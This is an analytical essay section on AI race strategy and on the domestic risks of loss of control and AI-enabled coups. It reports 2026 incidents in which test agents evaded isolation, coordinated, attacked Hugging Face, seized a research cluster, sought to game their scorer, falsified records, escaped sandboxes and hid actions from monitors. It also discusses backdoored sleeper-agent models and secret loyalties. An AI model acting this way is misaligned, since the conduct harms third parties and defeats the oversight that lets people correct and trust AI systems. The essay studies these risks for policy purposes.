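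The "entente" strategy is Dario Amodei's carrot-and-stick plan for a coalition of democracies. As *The Hopium Wars* quotes it, the coalition would get ahead by securing its chip supply, improving its AI quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. As it won more supporters, its remaining opponents would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept the same bargain as those supporters.

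The plan is easy to defend if an authoritarian government will race whatever the democracies do. In the worked game with C at 100, a state that holds back while its rival races gets −10, compared with 5 if it races too. Holding back is worse still if the rival would use its victory to conquer others. A secure lead might also improve safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result implies that a team far ahead of a known rival can take more precautions, and Amodei says a temporary advantage could be enough.

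Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told TIME that he saw no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win, because to him winning means having AI that works for people, which requires safety. Sarah Kreps goes further in Kreps and colleagues, arguing that accelerating AGI development could make the rivalry more stable by bringing clarity. It might do so if the new systems turned out to be less decisive than governments feared, but if they turned out to be more decisive, clarity could give the weaker side a reason to attack.

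The main weakness of the entente is the reaction it invites. Amodei hopes it could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when democracies had the upper hand. For Russian leaders, 1991 is the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman note that such language gives China and Russia clear grounds to fear for their security. A government that expects the entente to end its rule will assign losing a value far below zero, even if the democracies intend only to trade.

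The reaction could also cancel the safety benefit. If the democracies begin with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula gives a 60% chance of a safe outcome. If chip controls then increase the lead to 0.4 but also raise enmity to 0.8, the chance falls to 50%. These numbers are invented, but supporters of the entente need to show that their policies increase the lead proportionally more than the enmity.

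*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that an American supporter of racing has to believe that a project to gain a decisive strategic advantage is the country's best way to ensure that its values prevail. This must hold even after rivals respond with sabotage, a project of their own or a pre-emptive strike. It isn't enough to show that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one.

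Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. It depends on superintelligence giving its first owner a decisive military advantage and on governments understanding this. But a government that understands this has a strong reason to stop a rival's project by force. A race could avoid provoking an attack only if the other side didn't know what was at stake, didn't know about the project or thought it could win the race. The first contradicts the assumption that governments understand the advantage, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third requires a race so close that the leader may lose.

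This argument is strong against anyone who expects a sudden and total victory, but it matters less to someone who wants an ordinary economic and military lead, since rivals have lived with such leads before. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But the same chips and researchers serve both aims, so Beijing may not believe that Washington is seeking only a general advantage.

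Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but their argument doesn't depend on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. They think racing would increase the risk of catastrophe and nuclear instability and leave less time for safety research to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. They think cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits with much less risk. If winning brings less power over the losers, the case for racing is weaker, and rivals also have less reason to attack because they have less to fear from losing.

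*The Hopium Wars* calls the contest to build AGI a "suicide race", because both sides lose if either builds an AGI that nobody can control. It proposes that governments encourage "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular goals, and hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe. Each country would adopt these safety standards for its own protection, as it does for drugs and aircraft, so the first steps would not need a treaty. The United States and China could later align their rules and press other countries to follow.

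The proposal works best if both governments already think that C is very high. In 2025, however, TIME reported that the Trump administration was sceptical of the risk that AI could escape human control and worried more about losing to China. A government with that view would see the tool-AI plan as helping its rival. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether permanent rule by an authoritarian winner is more likely, or worse, than losing control of AGI, and on whether China would hold back if the United States did. A short pause that both sides could check would provide evidence of whether China would hold back, but the leader would lose some of its head start.

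## Loss of control and seizure of power on each path

Even if the United States and China stayed evenly matched or agreed to slow down together, each would still face two dangers at home. People could lose control of AI systems, or a small group could use them to seize power. Having an equally strong rival does little to prevent either. How serious each danger is depends partly on what a country uses general AI for.

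### The July attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented loss of control so far happened during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, which gives an AI agent software with a known flaw and tells it to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and unable to contact each other, but they got round both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

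METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their ExploitGym tasks worked, a surprisingly narrow aim. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already worked out the hidden data by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

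This behaviour doesn't require AI systems that want power. The agents had tasks they couldn't complete, rarely gave up, and influenced each other. One agent reasoned that the attack was arguably outside its task and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission to continue. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from copying private data.

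OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Monitoring software that OpenAI now uses would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but no such software was running on these tests.

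For about nine days, OpenAI could not constrain agents whose activities it didn't know about, though it could still shut them down once it noticed them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers this a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

The scale of the attack is better established than its motive. METR inferred the motive from the agents' messages and reasoning, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. Its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says it identified any important removals. METR also admits it took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent inquiries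 with deep access, which could take weeks or months.

### Two pauses in training

After the attack, OpenAI isolated the model most responsible and strengthened its security. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it intended to release. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

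The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some escaped through previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October.

This is a good argument for pausing to test, but outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs were enough. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations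 about unauthorised activity involving its agents. In November it disclosed that another agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

Both pauses depended on the company's own judgement. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### How the three uses compare

Four factors affect the risk of losing control. A holder in a hurry tests its system less. A system with more authority can do more damage before anyone stops it. Secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. More copies and users give more chances for something to go wrong.

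| Factor | Military use | Commercial use | Defensive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deploy early | Very high in a war or an arms race | High, because rivals compete for customers | High when attackers will soon have similar models |
| Authority of the system | Can include weapons and enemy networks | Usually one customer's files and accounts, but growing | Often includes administrative control of the network it protects |
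| Secrecy from outside checks | Highest | Low for products, much higher for models a company keeps for itself | Moderate, since defenders hide flaws until they repair them |
| Copies and users | Few users, but possibly many copies | The most of both | Fewer users, often with access to many machines |

A rough calculation shows how these factors trade off. Suppose customers give a commercial system 100 million tasks a day, and one task in a billion leads to serious unauthorised action. That would cause about 37 incidents a year. An army that gave the same system 10,000 tasks a day would have about one incident every 270 years. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public product could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If the army leaves out such protections and its rate is 100 times higher,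 it can expect an incident about every three years. If the system controls weapons, each incident could be far worse than a commercial one.

Commercial use therefore probably causes the most incidents, while military use probably causes the most dangerous ones. Defensive use is riskier than its purpose suggests, because the access a program needs to repair a hospital's network would also let it shut the network down. Defenders can reduce this risk by letting the AI propose repairs and having a separate system install them.

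The July attack doesn't fit neatly into any column. A commercial company was testing models with fewer protections than it used for paying customers, and it never meant to sell at least one of those models, so strict rules for released products would have done little to prevent the attack.

### What armies can learn from company tests

None of these incidents involved an army, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack. Armies also have some advantages over OpenAI, since they can keep AI on networks with no internet connection and have long experience with rules about who may use force. So the incidents don't show how often a military system would act without permission.

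They are still relevant, because an army that wants AI for cyberattacks needs the same skills and must switch off many of the same safeguards. War also produces impossible tasks. An agent ordered to disable a radar station it cannot reach might look for a route through a neutral country's telephone company. An army could train its agents to report that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now plans to do, and test them with orders they cannot carry out by permitted means.

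A military incident would be harder to contain politically. If the July agents had attacked a Chinese military network, China could have been under attack for nine days before Washington knew its own agents were responsible. An American denial in that time would have been honest but hard to believe. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a technical fault. When computer failures disrupted American banks and air traffic in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was to blame, though he himself was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

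An army may also be unable to pause. OpenAI lost 11 days of training, but an army that switched off its air-defence software for that long during a war could be defeated. To be able to pause, it would need a simpler backup system that its staff could still operate.

Dario Amodei warned in September that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The July agents coordinated poorly, ignoring each other's requests and getting in each other's way. That is some reason to doubt his forecast, though their successors may coordinate better.

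### Coups without accomplices

AI that obeys perfectly is dangerous if the wrong person gives the orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers and plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI can do the work of the people who might refuse, a plotter no longer needs their cooperation.

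Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might then pass on to the models they help to build. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into networks and invent weapons. Military use is the most direct route to a seizure of power, but commercial and defensive use can also lead to one, since a ministry may buy an office assistant or a network defence tool with a hidden loyalty.

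Replacing human commanders with copies of one AI model removes the protection against a coup that comes from many people deciding separately whether to obey. Suppose a coup needs 20 units to obey, and each human commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of one model command the units and all respond in the same way, a 10% chance that the model refuses means a 90% chance that all 20 obey. The same uniformity could help prevent a coup, because a model that reliably refuses illegal orders would refuse in every unit.

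Secret loyalties are hard to find by ordinary testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If a hidden instruction takes effect in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering it.

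Inspectors can find more when they have better access to a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), three of four teams found a model's concealed aim, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. A government that buys a model it can only query would be in much the same position as that team.

Constitutions divide power so that no one person can seize it, but this protection can depend on soldiers' reluctance to use force. It worked in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law within about three hours, but many of the soldiers had been reluctant to use force against them. An obedient automated force might have kept the legislators out, making their legal power to overrule the president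 much less effective.

Slow adoption is a better objection in the short term, because most soldiers and police officers still take orders from people. It is weaker once a small automated force can control a capital, since plotters then don't need to automate a whole army. Plotters would also take a large risk, because with few people left to check what the AI is doing, they could hand power to a system that nobody controls.

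### How citizens could lose influence gradually

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of the work people do now, citizens may keep their votes but lose much of the bargaining power that makes governments listen to them.

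The argument draws on the history of war and taxation. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, partly because so many who could not vote had fought in the First World War. By contrast, rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar income, can pay for the loyalty of soldiers and powerful families without taxing the rest of the population much, so they have less reason to share power.

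Suppose a government gets 85% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and purchases, and bad schools and hospitals make people 10% poorer. The government loses 8.5% of its revenue. If AI companies pay that 85% instead and people provide the other 15%, the same harm costs the government 1.5% of its revenue. It might still care about its citizens, but it has less financial reason to look after them.

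Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. Commercial use drives most of this disempowerment. Military use contributes by making soldiers less necessary, and defensive use can contribute if a government surveils protesters and calls it protection.

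Norway is a counterexample. It has a large oil income and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Pensioners are another. Few of them work or serve in armies, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. Both cases suggest that the vote by itself gives people a lot of power. But Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among younger people whom the state needs, so neither case shows what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone.

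Another reply is that a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues favour such taxes but warn that they could make citizens dependent on the state and give it economic power over them. A fund that citizens own directly, with payments a government cannot easily stop, would reduce this danger. A country that limits AI to protect human influence may also grow more slowly than its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues consider most such limits temporary unless countries coordinate.

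*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, questions the assumption that technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. If AI stops improving before it can replace most people, they will keep much of their bargaining power. Slow adoption would also give voters more time to respond, and most large firms still report no effect of AI on their earnings. But people could lose influence even if adoption is slow. Each ministry or company could have good reasons each time it replaced people with AI, and voters might notice the combined effect only when it was hard to reverse.

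Competition between companies makes a coup harder, because no single company supplies every ministry. But it also speeds up gradual disempowerment, because a company that keeps expensive human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### A defence ministry with one supplier

If a ministry uses one company's models to run its communications, supply its bases and direct its drones, the minister or someone at the company could misuse the models. A single mistake in training could also affect every system at once.

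Davidson and his co-authors recommend buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose each supplier has an independent 2% chance of hiding a disloyal instruction in its models. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance that the whole force is compromised. With two suppliers that each control half, the chance that both halves are compromised falls to 0.04%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 4%. If half the force is enough to take the capital, adding the second supplier almost doubles the chance that a compromised force could do so.

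The second supplier helps much more if neither supplier's systems can act in the capital without approval from the other's. Parliament or a court could also hold one of the keys needed to deploy forces at home. Waiting for approval might take too long when stopping missiles, but a delay is desirable before a government deploys troops against its own parliament. The ministry would need people outside its chain of command to check that an update had not removed these rules, and secrecy would make this difficult.

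A supplier that can refuse orders can check a minister planning a coup, much as a general can. But the ministry has good reason to object if the supplier can also refuse in wartime, which was part of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. If parliament wrote and published a list of forbidden domestic uses, less would depend on the judgement of the supplier or the ministry.

These protections would not give soldiers back the influence they lose when AI replaces them. The ministry could be well protected against a coup and still need fewer and fewer citizens, so the argument about gradual loss of influence applies to it even if every order is lawful.

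### A company richer than most states

Anthropic's recent sales are running at nearly $70 billion a year, more than most governments collect in revenue. This doesn't make it more powerful than those governments, because most of its money goes on computing and staff, it has no police, and the states that host its data centres can cut off the electricity or arrest the managers.

Law can also restrain a company in ways that are hard to apply to an army. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it kept testing advanced models although it knew its safeguards were inadequate. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state says OpenAI acknowledged in its own investigation at least 80 cases in which agents exceeded their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations and objects that California singled it out for a problem the whole industry faces.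 Whatever the court decides, a lawsuit can force a company to reveal documents, though usually only after the harm has happened.

A small country is in a weaker position. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, and the Irish government fought the order in court for eight years. It said it was defending its tax system, but it also had an interest in keeping large employers and taxpayers. A country that relied on one AI company for much of its revenue and its public services would find it even harder to enforce a law the company disliked.

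For now, employees limit what a company's leaders can do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within days. Those employees used their power to support a leader, but staff could also use it against one who wanted to build a secret loyalty into the company's models. If AI did most of the research, a threat to resign would put much less pressure on leaders, and fewer people could discover the secret loyalty.

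The East India Company shows how long it can take a strong state to regain control of a rich company. By the early nineteenth century this British trading company ruled much of India and had an army about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament began to regulate it seriously in 1773 but did not take over the company's territories until 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. A company with automated forces would have fewer soldiers who could rebel.
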